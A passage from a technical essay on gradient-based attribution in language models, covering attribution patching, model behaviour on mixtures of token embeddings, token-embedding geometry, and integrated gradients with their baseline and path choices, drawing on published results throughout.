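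The curvature term seems to account for only part of the advantage. In one test, at least one of the full method's top five tokens lay in the passage with the evidence on 86 per cent of examples. This fell to 77 per cent without curvature, 73 without masking and 70 without the attention term, so removing curvature made the smallest difference. HETA's reported scores on one alignment measure also range from 4.25 to 5.10 across four models, but the published formula cannot give more than 1 because it normalises the attributions to sum to one. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

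### Shortlists that the model checks

A rough estimate is more useful when it only selects candidates to test on the model. AutoPrompt, a 2020 method that searches for prompts to draw knowledge out of a language model, uses the HotFlip estimate this way. For one position in the prompt, it uses the estimate to choose a shortlist of replacement tokens, then runs the model with each of them and keeps the best. The estimate only has to be accurate enough to put a good token on the shortlist.

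The gradient is much better at shortlisting candidate swaps than at picking the best one. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) reports that the gradient ranked the best swap first 9 per cent of the time and in the top ten 58 per cent of the time. Gradient explanations usually show the reader the ranking without testing the shortlisted swaps on the model.

### Swapping internal activations

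The most systematic measurements of the estimate's accuracy come from research on which parts of a language model produce a given behaviour. The standard test in this research is activation patching, in which researchers run the model on one prompt but replace a single component's activation (the numbers it computes) with its activation from a similar prompt. The resulting change in the output is that component's effect.

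Each component needs its own run, which quickly becomes expensive. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. It uses the HotFlip formula with activations in place of embeddings:

$$\Delta L \approx (a' - a)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

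where $L$ is the output measure, $a$ is the component's activation on the first prompt and $a'$ its activation on the second.

Patching the embedding of the only token that differs between two prompts is exactly a word swap. Patching deeper in the network combines one activation from the second prompt with all the others from the first, and perhaps no text would produce that combination. Researchers can still measure the true effect, so these experiments show how accurate first-order estimates are for steps as large as those a change of words causes, though most of the experiments do not swap tokens directly.

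Kramár and colleagues found two common ways in which the estimate misses important components. One is saturation in attention, the mechanism that sets how much each position draws on the others. As a single input to an attention weight changes, the weight follows an S-shaped curve like the one in the "great" example. If the weight is on a flat part of the curve for the first prompt but not for the second, the gradient is close to zero and the estimate misses the change. They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all the attention inputs together takes less computation than two forward passes.

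The other problem is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.10. If the estimate of the reduction is 11 per cent too large, the estimated total is 0.001 instead of 0.10. To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer with that layer's contribution removed, and average the absolute values of the results.

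They recommend using attribution patching as a filter, then running real patching on the components with the largest estimates. This removes false positives but cannot recover important components whose estimates were too small, so they also patch random groups of the remaining components to bound the size of any missed effect. Even without the two fixes, attribution patching outperformed every alternative they tested for finding important components with little compute.

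### How well the estimates agree with real effects

In *RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared estimated and real effects in eight models. They used 100 pairs of prompts of the form "After John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the expected answer is "Mary". The second prompt in each pair swapped the roles of the two names.

They also tested a modified estimate called relevance patching (RelP). As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes it, RelP multiplies the same activation difference by a gradient from a replacement model, which computes the same outputs but has a different backward pass. For example, the activation function GELU multiplies its input $x$ by $\Phi(x)$, and RelP treats $\Phi(x)$ as a constant. This replaces the slope of the curve at $x$ with the slope of a straight line from the origin to that point on the curve.

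The table gives correlations with real patching for four of the models, first for attribution patching and then for RelP. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output, and the MLPs are the parts of each layer that process each position separately.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
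| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

The plain gradient estimate ranges from almost perfect to useless, sometimes within one model. In GPT-2 small, it closely tracks the attention outputs but barely tracks the MLP outputs. RelP is better in nearly every case, but both methods do poorly on Qwen2-7B. Although that is the largest model tested, one model isn't enough to tell whether size is the reason.

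The "great" example suggests why RelP helps. The line from zero to "great" has a slope of 0.5, so the same rule estimates a change of −1.5 for the swap to "awful", close to the true −2.0. But for the swap to "good", it estimates −0.5 when the true change is −0.005, and the ordinary gradient is closer. The two swaps need different slopes, so no single slope at "great" can be right for both.

RelP's estimates can agree better with measured effects, but RelP takes its rules from layer-wise relevance propagation. Sundararajan and colleagues criticised that method for breaking implementation invariance, an axiom that the plain gradient satisfies.

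Estimates that are all ten times too small can still correlate perfectly with the real effects, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) instead measured the average error for the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects. Across 14 combinations of model and task, attribution patching had an error of between 7 and 69 per cent.

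They then added the second-order term, using the curvature of the whole network at the starting activation. This reduced the error in 13 of the 14 cases. When they swapped names in prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, the error fell from 20 to 8 per cent. The exception was the same name-swapping task in Pythia-410M, a small open model, where the error rose from 22 to 47 per cent because the step was too large for the curvature at the starting point to predict the change. In the factual-recall task, where a random token replaced a word in the prompt, the correction helped only slightly, and the error stayed above 35 per cent in every model. Random replacements caused smaller errors in a number-comparison task, so the choice of replacement alone does not explain the difference.

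Most of the curvature came from outside the component. Zhang and Wang found that the network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the component's own activation function, and almost uncorrelated with it. Recomputing one saturated step exactly, as Kramár and colleagues do for attention, therefore corrects only part of the error.

Zhang and Wang also propose a warning score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. They suggest flagging an estimate as unreliable when its score is above 0.3. The score for changing "great" to "awful" is 9, so the estimate is flagged, even though the corrected estimate is still wrong. On Pythia-410M, the threshold flagged 89 per cent of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the flagged components had errors that large.

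Splitting the step into several parts and correcting each one works better. Five parts brought the error for the Llama name swaps down to 3.5 per cent and repaired most of the damage in Pythia. In the "great" example, six parts give −2.08, close to the true −2.0. But the added gradients come from points on the line between the two embeddings, and in a real model those points almost never correspond to tokens. The calculation is also hard to justify for a single swap, because even the one-step correction needs a forward pass and two backward passes, while one forward pass on the altered sentence gives the exact answer.

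## Halfway between two words: what models do with vectors that are no token

Splitting a word swap into small steps means running the model on vectors between the two words' embeddings. No text produces these vectors, and Harbecke concludes that the network's behaviour on them is meaningless. But anyone with access to the embeddings can replace a word's embedding with such a vector, run the model and look at the output.

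### Apples and bananas

Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, did this with six open models: Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B, Phi-3 Medium, Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. They mixed the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas",

$$e_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,e_{\text{apples}} + \alpha\,e_{\text{bananas}}$$

and increased $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. The two ends are real tokens and everything in between is a non-token point. They used the mixture in place of the noun in ordinary prompts and recorded the probabilities of the next token.

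When the prompt was "Are they red?", with the mixture in place of "they", the answer changed smoothly from "yes" to "no" as the mixture moved from apples to bananas. When the question was whether they are a fruit, Llama 3 answered "yes" at every point. Similarly, for mixtures of cats and dogs, it always answered that the mixture was an animal, but its answer on whether the mixture meowed depended on the proportions.

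When asked for the most common colour at points between "apples" and "bananas", Llama 3, Gemma, Mistral and, to some extent, Gemma 2 answered "green". Marro and colleagues take this to mean that the models represent a fruit between the two that is neither red nor yellow.

A simpler explanation is that the models mix their answers for apples and bananas. Apples are often green, and so are unripe bananas. Suppose a model gives "red" 50 per cent and "green" 40 for apples, and "yellow" 50 per cent and "green" 40 for bananas. Averaging these probabilities gives "green" 40 per cent and the other two 25 each, so "green" can be the most likely answer without the model representing a new fruit. Another of their checks fits this explanation. When they asked the models to repeat the word, the only likely answers were tokens related to apples or bananas.

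### Fifty pairs of objects

A larger experiment in the same paper shows that averaging does not explain everything. Marro and colleagues chose 50 pairs of objects and wrote four yes-or-no questions for each pair: one about a property both objects have, one about a property neither has, and two about properties only one has. They moved from one object to the other in 40 steps. Mixing only works if both versions of the question have the same number of tokens, and 712 of the 1,200 combinations of model and question met this condition.

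| Model | Usable questions | Steepest slope | Outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 148 | 5.0 | 32% |
| Llama 2 13B | 68 | 9.0 | 24% |
| Gemma 7B | 168 | 5.1 | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 168 | 5.4 | 10% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 68 | 9.3 | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | 92 | 7.4 | 23% |
| All | 712 | 6.2 | 21% |

The third column gives the fastest rate of change in the answer's probability, divided by the gap between the probability's highest and lowest values. If the whole path has length 1, a probability that changes at a constant rate scores 1, and one that jumps from lowest to highest in a single step scores 40. The average score is 6.2, which is much closer to the score for a steady change than to the score for a jump.

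The last column gives the share of questions for which the probability of "yes" or "no" went at least 0.05 outside the range set by the two real words. An average of two outputs can't leave that range, so in about a fifth of cases the network did something at the mixture that it did at neither word. (The published formula adds two probabilities where it should subtract them. This is presumably a misprint, because adding them would usually give far more than the reported average excess of 0.03.)

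### What this means for a gradient at "apples"

These results support gradient explanations in one respect. Between words, the outputs of the six models changed in a much more orderly way than random jumps, although almost none of these points had appeared in training. So a gradient taken at or between tokens describes a real pattern in the network, at least along lines between related words. If the outputs had jumped at random, the derivative at a word would have depended on arbitrary details of a tiny region around it.

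But that pattern need not say much about the words at either end. Suppose the probability of "no" follows an S-shaped curve from apples to bananas,

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-25(\alpha-0.5)}}$$

whose steepest slope, 6.25, is close to the average in the table. Its slope at the "apples" end is only about 0.0001. The gradient there predicts that changing "apples" to "bananas" raises the probability of "no" by 0.0001, when it actually rises by almost 1. This is the saturation problem again, on a curve with no jumps at all. Marro and colleagues do not report slopes at the two ends, so we don't know how often real models behave this way.

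The outputs in the middle of the path raise a different problem. The network outputs "green" when the vector in the question is 50 per cent banana, but no sentence produces that vector. The output shows what the network computes at that point, but it doesn't explain the network's output for any sentence. An explanation that uses gradients from the middle of the path needs a further argument to connect them to the sentence at the end.

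The experiment also covers only straight lines between words of the same kind, while the gradient covers every direction.

### Prompts that read as one task and perform another

The results are much less orderly when an optimiser chooses the direction. In prompt tuning, researchers leave a language model unchanged and learn a short series of vectors to place before its input so that the model performs some task. The learned vectors almost never match the vector of any token. A natural way to interpret them is to replace each one with the nearest token and read the result.

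Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested whether such a reading reveals what the vectors do. They used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and five classification tasks, including film reviews and news topics. They also collected 62 texts that had nothing to do with these tasks: 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences. For each combination of task and text, they started from the text's own embeddings and looked for vectors $p$ that minimised

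$$\ell(p) + \gamma\,\frac{\lVert p - p_{\text{text}}\rVert^2}{L}$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on the task, $p_{\text{text}}$ is the list of embeddings of the unrelated text, $L$ is its length in tokens and $\gamma$ was 0.01. The second term keeps the vectors close to the text.

The search nearly always succeeded. When classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the vectors were 91.9 per cent accurate, and their nearest tokens overlapped 98 per cent with the unrelated text. Vectors trained without the constraint were 92.4 per cent accurate. On four of the five tasks, the overlap was at least 94 per cent and the relative loss of accuracy at most 2 per cent. On the fifth, which sorts questions by the type of answer they need, the overlap was 86 per cent. One set of vectors sorted news stories with 89 per cent accuracy, though its nearest tokens formed an instruction to write down the conclusion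 that follows from combining Fact 1 and Fact 2. Another set rated film reviews, and its nearest tokens formed a line of computer code.

Vectors that read as a correct description of the task lost 1.6 per cent of accuracy on average, about the same as those that read as unrelated text.

Khashabi and colleagues explain this by dividing embedding space into one region per token, made up of all the points nearer to that token than to any other. Each region holds infinitely many points. A deep network can compute very different things at different points in the same region, and its training on text doesn't require it to treat them all as the same word.

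An optimiser searched for these vectors, so the result shows that such points exist but not that they are typical. The "nearest" token is the one with the largest dot product, which does not guarantee that it is close to the vector, since doubling the vector's length leaves its nearest token unchanged. The effect also requires several vectors in combination, and the overlap fell below 60 per cent with prompts of only four tokens.

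Still, the steepest direction matters for explanations, because an optimiser follows the gradient. The gradient's L2 norm is the rate of change in that direction. A large norm may mean that the output depends heavily on the word. It may also mean that a nearby point still reads as the same word but produces a different output.

Khashabi and colleagues draw a similar lesson about using gradients to find what input makes a model output "Joe Biden". The search will probably find an input that works, but that input is unlikely to be fluent or to describe Biden. They think gradients remain useful when the search is restricted to sensible substitutions, such as replacing "blue" with other colours.

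### Reasoning with mixed embeddings

Mixtures of embeddings have since become a practical tool. Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. At each step the model computes a probability for every token, software picks one, and the embedding of that token becomes the next input. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, proposed skipping the choice and feeding back the average of the embeddings, weighted by their probabilities:

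$$\tilde e = \sum_k p_k\,e_k$$

If the model gives one token 60 per cent and another 40, the next input is a 60/40 mixture of their embeddings. In practice, the mixture included only the 10 or 15 most probable tokens. The final answer still consists of ordinary tokens, and the method involves no training.

They reported small gains for QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. Its average score on four sets of mathematics and science questions rose from 83.8 to 86.3 per cent, and its reasoning became 12 per cent shorter. But they chose the combination of two of the method's settings that gave the best results, which tends to make a method look better than it is.

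Both settings control a rule that ends the reasoning after a long run of confident steps. Without it, the model was liable to repeat itself until it reached the length limit, which Zhang, He and colleagues attribute to the mixtures being out of distribution. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the model solved 25 with the rule and 22 without it.

They also tried a plain average of the five most probable tokens, which solved only 2 of the 30. Like the weighted mixture, a plain average lies in the convex hull of the token embeddings (the set of all their possible mixtures), so lying between real words is not enough to make a vector usable. But the result doesn't clearly show that the network fails at unfamiliar points, because a plain average gives the fifth token a fifth of the weight even when the model was almost certain of the first. The vector may have been easy to process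 but carried the wrong content.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, got worse results with the same software. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the weighted mixtures scored 2 to 6 points below ordinary sampled tokens in each of three models. To find out why, they ran steps from QwQ-32B's reasoning three times each: with the mixture, with only its most probable token, and with only its second most probable token. The model's predictions from the mixture were nearly identical to those from the most probable token and often completely different from those from the second.

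That could mean that one token has nearly all the weight in most mixtures. So they also picked steps where the two leading tokens meant different things, and set the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 by hand. In the first two or three layers, the intermediate results showed traces of both tokens. In later layers, the first token dominated and traces of the second faded. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) similarly reports that replacing a mixture with its most probable token made little difference to the computation in QwQ-32B and a much smaller model.

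This result is compatible with the gradual change from apples to bananas, because a network can respond smoothly to every mixture and still treat most of them as one word or the other. On the S-shaped curve above, 92 per cent of the change has happened by the time the mixture is 60 per cent the second word. The gradient is therefore small near both words and large only in a narrow band between them.

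Later methods try to keep the mixtures usable. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) adds random variation to the weights and trains the model on the results. It also notes that points in the convex hull are not all equally meaningful to a model. *CoTS* (2026) leaves the model unchanged but blends each mixture with the embedding of one real token, because repeatedly feeding in mixtures can make the output unstable or repetitive.

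Harbecke's argument applies only partly to these systems. If a model receives mixtures in normal use, changing the weights slightly gives another input that could occur. At the steps that use mixtures, a small change is therefore about as well defined as it is for a photograph. But a mixture of 15 tokens can vary in only 14 directions, since the weights must add up to one, while the embedding has thousands of dimensions. And the user's prompt, which is usually what people want explained, still consists of tokens.

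### Do token embeddings lie on a smooth surface?

A text is an isolated point, without the natural directions for small changes that a photograph has. One could object that token embeddings are samples from a smooth surface of meanings, just as photographs are samples from the surface of natural images. A small movement along that surface would then be a small change of meaning, even if no token had exactly the resulting meaning.

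Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested the token embeddings of GPT-2, Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*. Their null hypothesis, the assumption they tried to refute, was that the embeddings around a given token lie on a smooth surface without sharp curvature.

The test counts how many tokens lie within a distance $r$ of the chosen one. If tokens are spread evenly over a flat sheet, doubling the distance multiplies the count by 4. In a solid block it multiplies the count by 8, and on a surface with $d$ dimensions by $2^d$. In logarithms,

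$$\log N(r) \approx d\,\log r + \text{constant}$$

so a plot of one logarithm against the other is a straight line whose slope is the number of dimensions. Around the hash sign in GPT-2, for example, the slope is about 53. If the line bends, the number of dimensions appears to change with distance, which should not happen on a smooth surface at short range. Robinson and colleagues rejected the null hypothesis for a token when the bend was significant at the 0.001 level.

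| Model | Tokens | Rejections | Expected by chance | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 50 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 32 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 32 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 50 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

A single genuine exception refutes the claim that all of a model's tokens lie on a smooth surface, so the 68 tokens matter even though they are a tiny share of the 50,257. A cone, for example, is smooth everywhere except at its tip, but the tip alone is enough to stop it being a smooth surface.

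Some of the exceptions may not be genuine. At the 0.001 level, a test wrongly rejects about one smooth neighbourhood in a thousand. Unless the p-values are already corrected for the number of tokens tested, these errors would account for most of the rejections in each model (fourth column). The smallest p-values are stronger evidence, because they remain at about 0.01 or less in every model after being multiplied by the number of tokens, a standard correction for multiple tests.

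The estimated dimensions also suggest that GPT-2's token vectors do not lie on a single connected smooth surface, which would have the same number of dimensions everywhere. At short range, a quarter of tokens have an estimate of 20 or less, and another quarter have 531 or more. These estimates are rough, but only very large errors could make them consistent with a single number of dimensions.

Robinson and colleagues also tested a looser hypothesis, which allows the number of dimensions to fall as the distance grows. For example, a long strip of paper has two dimensions up close but looks like a line from far away. This hypothesis failed for 19 tokens in GPT-2, three in Mistral, one in Llemma and none in Pythia.

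The test found no bend for the other 50,189 tokens in GPT-2, but this does not establish smoothness. A bend may have been too slight to detect, or there may have been too few tokens nearby to reveal it. The test also cannot detect anything at distances shorter than the gap to the nearest token, which are the distances that matter for a derivative.

Rejections also have limits, because a smooth surface can pass through any finite set of points if it curves sharply enough. The test can therefore rule out only gently curved surfaces. The researchers chose the range of distances by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens, and a different range might reject different tokens. They also predict from theory that prompts containing the rejected tokens will produce less stable outputs, but they did not run the models to check.

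The result mainly removes a possible repair for gradient explanations. On a gently curved surface, we could keep the part of the gradient that runs along the surface and discard the rest, as Bordt and colleagues do for images. But the rejected tokens in GPT-2 include ordinary words such as "affect", "wins" and "laughable", so we could not rely on this repair even for everyday text.

Staying close to real words is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. A point whose nearest token is "apples" can still make the network do something unrelated, as the tuned prompts did, and there is no dependable surface that shows which small movements preserve the meaning. This matters for versions of integrated gradients that choose a path passing near real words. Such a path may avoid some of the strangest inputs, but only running the model on its points can show whether the model treats them like the nearby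 words.

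## Integrated gradients: a path from padding to a word

Integrated gradients splits a large change into small steps and adds up the gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed the method in 2017 as a fix for saturation. Their example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so its gradient at an input of 2 is zero.

Their method compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$ and moves from one to the other in a straight line. The attribution of the $i$-th number in the input is

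$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The integral is the average derivative along the line, and the factor in front is the distance between the number's start and end values. In the example, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the full change in the output.

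For an image with a black baseline, the path multiplies every pixel value by $\alpha$, so the image fades in from black. The network's score for "dog" may level off while the image is still dim, so the gradient at full brightness is close to zero. Most of the attribution then comes from the dimmer images, where the score is still rising.

The attributions always add up to the difference between the two outputs:

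$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. It follows from the chain rule. At each point on the line, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum of all the derivatives, each multiplied by the change in its input number from the start of the line to the end. Integrating this rate along the line gives the total change in the output. Software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points, and completeness can be used to check the approximation. Between 20 and 300 points usually brought the total within 5 per cent of the true change, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000.

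Even for images, integrated gradients can miss pixels that matter. With a black baseline, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for a black pixel, so the pixel gets no credit even if the network uses it to recognise a black dog.

### Fading in a sentence

For text, a token's attribution is the sum of the attributions of all the numbers in its embedding. This sum equals the dot product of the average gradient with $e - e'$, where $e$ is the token's embedding and $e'$ is the baseline's. Sundararajan and colleagues used a vector of zeros as the baseline. They acknowledge that this is not a valid input, unlike a black image, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero, so the zero vector is the limiting case of an unimportant word. Others use the padding token, which is in the vocabulary.

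With either baseline, every position moves from the baseline to its word at the same time. At $\alpha = 0.5$, each position holds a vector halfway between the baseline vector and its word's embedding, and no text produces such a sequence of vectors. A photograph at half brightness, by contrast, still shows the same scene, and an image network has probably seen dark photographs in training.

*Jacobian Scopes* examined the gradients along such a path in a large language model, for a prompt whose decisive word was "Columbia". Integrated gradients scored the earliest tokens too highly and obscured "Columbia". The distortion came mostly from the start of the path. When the embeddings were at about 1 per cent of their normal size, the gradients were large and concentrated on the first few positions. The paper attributes this to the attention sink, a tendency of language models to direct attention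 to the first tokens regardless of what they are. Halfway along the path, the highest scores often went to function words such as "and".

Normalisation may add to the problem. Language models usually rescale vectors to a standard size inside each layer, so a step of fixed length has a much greater effect on a very short embedding than on one of normal length. The gradients would then be largest where the input least resembles text, and the integral includes them at full weight.

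This example is a single prompt from a paper that proposes a rival method. The paper also reduced each token's attributions to their L2 norm, so positive and negative contributions could not cancel. In its larger comparison, integrated gradients came first in one of twelve model and dataset combinations. *GrAInS* found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried.

### Which baseline?

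In the earlier example, the score was $\tanh(3e)$ and "great" had the embedding 2. Because of completeness, the attribution of "great" is its score minus the score at the baseline. This gives 1.0 for a baseline of zero, 2.0 for a baseline at "awful" and 0.005 for a baseline at "good". All three are correct, and they measure how much "great" adds compared with a neutral word, an insult and fainter praise, respectively.

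The baseline can also change which word gets the larger attribution, even in a linear model, where the gradient is the same everywhere. Suppose a model computes $2x + y$ for two words with embeddings $x = 1$ and $y = 3$. The attributions are 2 and 3 if the baseline is 0 at both positions, but 6 and 5 if it is −2.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* lists several possible baselines for text: a vector of zeros, the average embedding, the token for unknown words and the mask token. BERT and similar models learn by predicting words that a mask token has replaced. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues for the mask token because its embedding has been trained to stand in for any word, whereas an untrained padding vector might lie close to some words and far from others. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the same choice for a diffusion language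 model, which is trained to fill in masked tokens throughout a text. It adds that models that write one token at a time have no such trained baseline.

The argument is good for the two ends of the path but weaker for the points between them, because masked training puts either a real token or the mask at each position, never a mixture of the two.

Experiments have produced conflicting results about which baseline is best. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no clear pattern in its integrated gradients and suggested that the zero baseline might be the cause. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, favoured zero. Their model, based on RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT), rates how strongly a text expresses agency, the capacity to set and pursue goals. On four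 datasets, the mask baseline had the worst faithfulness scores, by a small but statistically significant margin. Zero, padding and the average embedding were about equally good. The zero baseline also gave the model output closest to zero, so its attributions came closest to adding up to the score itself.

Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, applied the same test to padding and mask tokens and preferred the mask. Their model's output was 0.05 for an input of 25 mask tokens and 0.80 for 25 padding tokens. An explanation of a text therefore depends on the baseline token, which users have to choose again for each model.

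### Completeness fixes the total and the path decides the split

Take the two models of "New York" again: model A computes $xy$, model B computes $xy^2$, and they agree on all four texts in their language. With the empty text as the baseline, the straight line consists of the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. Model A's gradient there is $(\alpha, \alpha)$, so the attributions are

$$\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = \tfrac12 \quad\text{and}\quad \int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = \tfrac12$$

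Model B's gradient is $(\alpha^2, 2\alpha^2)$, which gives

$$\int_0^1 \alpha^2\,d\alpha = \tfrac13 \quad\text{and}\quad \int_0^1 2\alpha^2\,d\alpha = \tfrac23$$

Both pairs add up to 1, the difference between the scores of "New York" and the empty text. But "York" gets twice as much credit as "New" in model B, and again this comes from points that don't correspond to any text.

Nothing in the formula's logic requires a straight line. Completeness holds for any smooth path, and we could instead change one word and then the other:

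| Path from the empty text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both words together | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/3, 2/3) |
| "New", then "York" | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| "York", then "New" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

If "New" comes first, adding it leaves the score at 0, so it gets no credit. Adding "York" then raises the score from 0 to 1, so "York" gets all the credit. The two models always have the same attributions on these paths, because each leg runs from one real text to another and changes only one word. By completeness, that word's credit is the difference between the model's outputs on the two texts, and both models give the same outputs on text. But the credit depends on the order in which the words are added. Averaging over both orders removes this dependence and gives (1/2, 1/2) for either model, which is the Shapley value that SHAP estimates.

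How far can the straight line be misled? The family $f_c(x,y) = xy + c\,xy(y-1)$ agrees with model A on every text, and its integrated gradients are

$$\left(\tfrac12 - \tfrac{c}{6},\ \ \tfrac12 + \tfrac{c}{6}\right)$$

The plain gradient for "York" was $1 + c$, so averaging along the line makes the explanation six times less sensitive to $c$. But $c$ can still be any number. With $c = -3$, "New" gets all the attribution, and with $c = 3$, "York" does. With $c = -6$, "New" gets 3/2 and "York" gets −1/2. In integrated gradients, the sum of the attributions depends only on the network's outputs for the text and the baseline, which can both be checked, but the division between words depends on the network's behaviour at non-token points.

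Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line with an axiom. If swapping two variables never changes the function, and the variables have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they should get equal credit. They prove that the straight line is the only single path that guarantees this. Like implementation invariance, the axiom applies to functions of real numbers. Swapping the presence of "New" and "York" never changes model B's score for a text, but the axiom does not apply because $xy^2$ and $yx^2$ can differ when $x$ and $y$ are between 0 and 1.

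The axioms also allow averages over several paths, as Sundararajan and colleagues note and *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) repeats. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), the straight line credits only $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value along the whole path, while the Shapley value gives each variable half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one of these results somewhat subjective. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to some of the 2017 uniqueness claims, and it offers new sets of axioms that single out the method.

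### Bending the path towards words

If points far from any word cause the trouble, one remedy is to bend the path so that it stays near words. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, start from the word and work back to the padding token, repeating two operations:

1. **Anchor search.** Look among the current word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary, up to 500 of them, and pick one as the anchor.
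2. **Monotone adjustment.** Check each number in the anchor's embedding. If it lies between the word's value and the baseline's value, keep it. Otherwise replace it with a value slightly closer to the baseline than the word's own.

The adjusted vector becomes a point on the path, and the search continues from the anchor. Suppose the word is at (4, 2), the baseline is at (0, 0) and the path has four steps. An anchor at (3, 3) keeps its first number because 3 lies between 0 and 4. Its second number is outside the range 0 to 2, so it becomes $2 - 2/4 = 1.5$. The path therefore passes through (3, 1.5), which is 1.5 from the anchor and again a non-token point.

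Sanyal and Ren tried two rules for choosing the anchor. The greedy rule picks the neighbour that the adjustment moves least, and the max-count rule picks the one with the most numbers already in range. To measure how close a path stays to real words, they define the word-approximation error,

$$\text{WAE} = \frac1m \sum_{k=1}^{m} \min_{v \in V} \lVert w^k - v \rVert$$

where $w^k$ is the $k$-th of $m$ points on the path and $V$ is the set of token embeddings. This is the average distance from a point on the path to the nearest token.

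They tested the method on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller BERT), each trained to classify three collections of film reviews. The main measure, log-odds, is the average change in the log-probability of the predicted class when the top-scoring 20 per cent of words are replaced with padding. A score of −0.95 means the probability typically falls to 39 per cent of its earlier value. More negative scores are better, assuming that removing important words should hurt the prediction. The table gives log-odds, with the word-approximation error in brackets.

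| Dataset and model | Straight line | Greedy | Max-count |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, DistilBERT | −0.950 (0.344) | −1.222 (0.229) | −1.259 (0.227) |
| SST2, RoBERTa | −0.738 (0.669) | −0.756 (0.460) | −0.826 (0.439) |
| SST2, BERT | −0.670 (0.302) | −0.879 (0.249) | −0.777 (0.173) |
| IMDB, DistilBERT | −0.446 (0.379) | −0.878 (0.256) | −0.795 (0.255) |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | −0.733 (0.708) | −0.683 (0.484) | −0.470 (0.470) |
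| IMDB, BERT | −0.641 (0.333) | −1.152 (0.287) | −0.995 (0.190) |
| Rotten Tomatoes, DistilBERT | −0.424 (0.348) | −0.501 (0.329) | −0.467 (0.230) |
| Rotten Tomatoes, RoBERTa | −0.368 (0.677) | −0.393 (0.465) | −0.361 (0.444) |
| Rotten Tomatoes, BERT | −0.789 (0.305) | −1.056 (0.251) | −0.874 (0.178) |

The better of the two rules beats the straight line in eight of nine cases, sometimes by a lot. The rules do less well on other measures. One is sufficiency, which measures how much the prediction changes when only the top-scoring words are kept. With BERT, multiplying the gradient by the input does better on sufficiency than either rule on all three datasets.

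Sanyal and Ren also showed annotators 50 sentences from each of two datasets, with words highlighted by three methods, and asked them to rank the explanations by how well they justified the model's prediction. The bent path had a better average rank than the straight line on both datasets, with p-values below 0.001. But annotators can only judge whether the highlighted words look like good reasons, not whether the explanation is faithful to the model.

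### Is it the closeness that helps?

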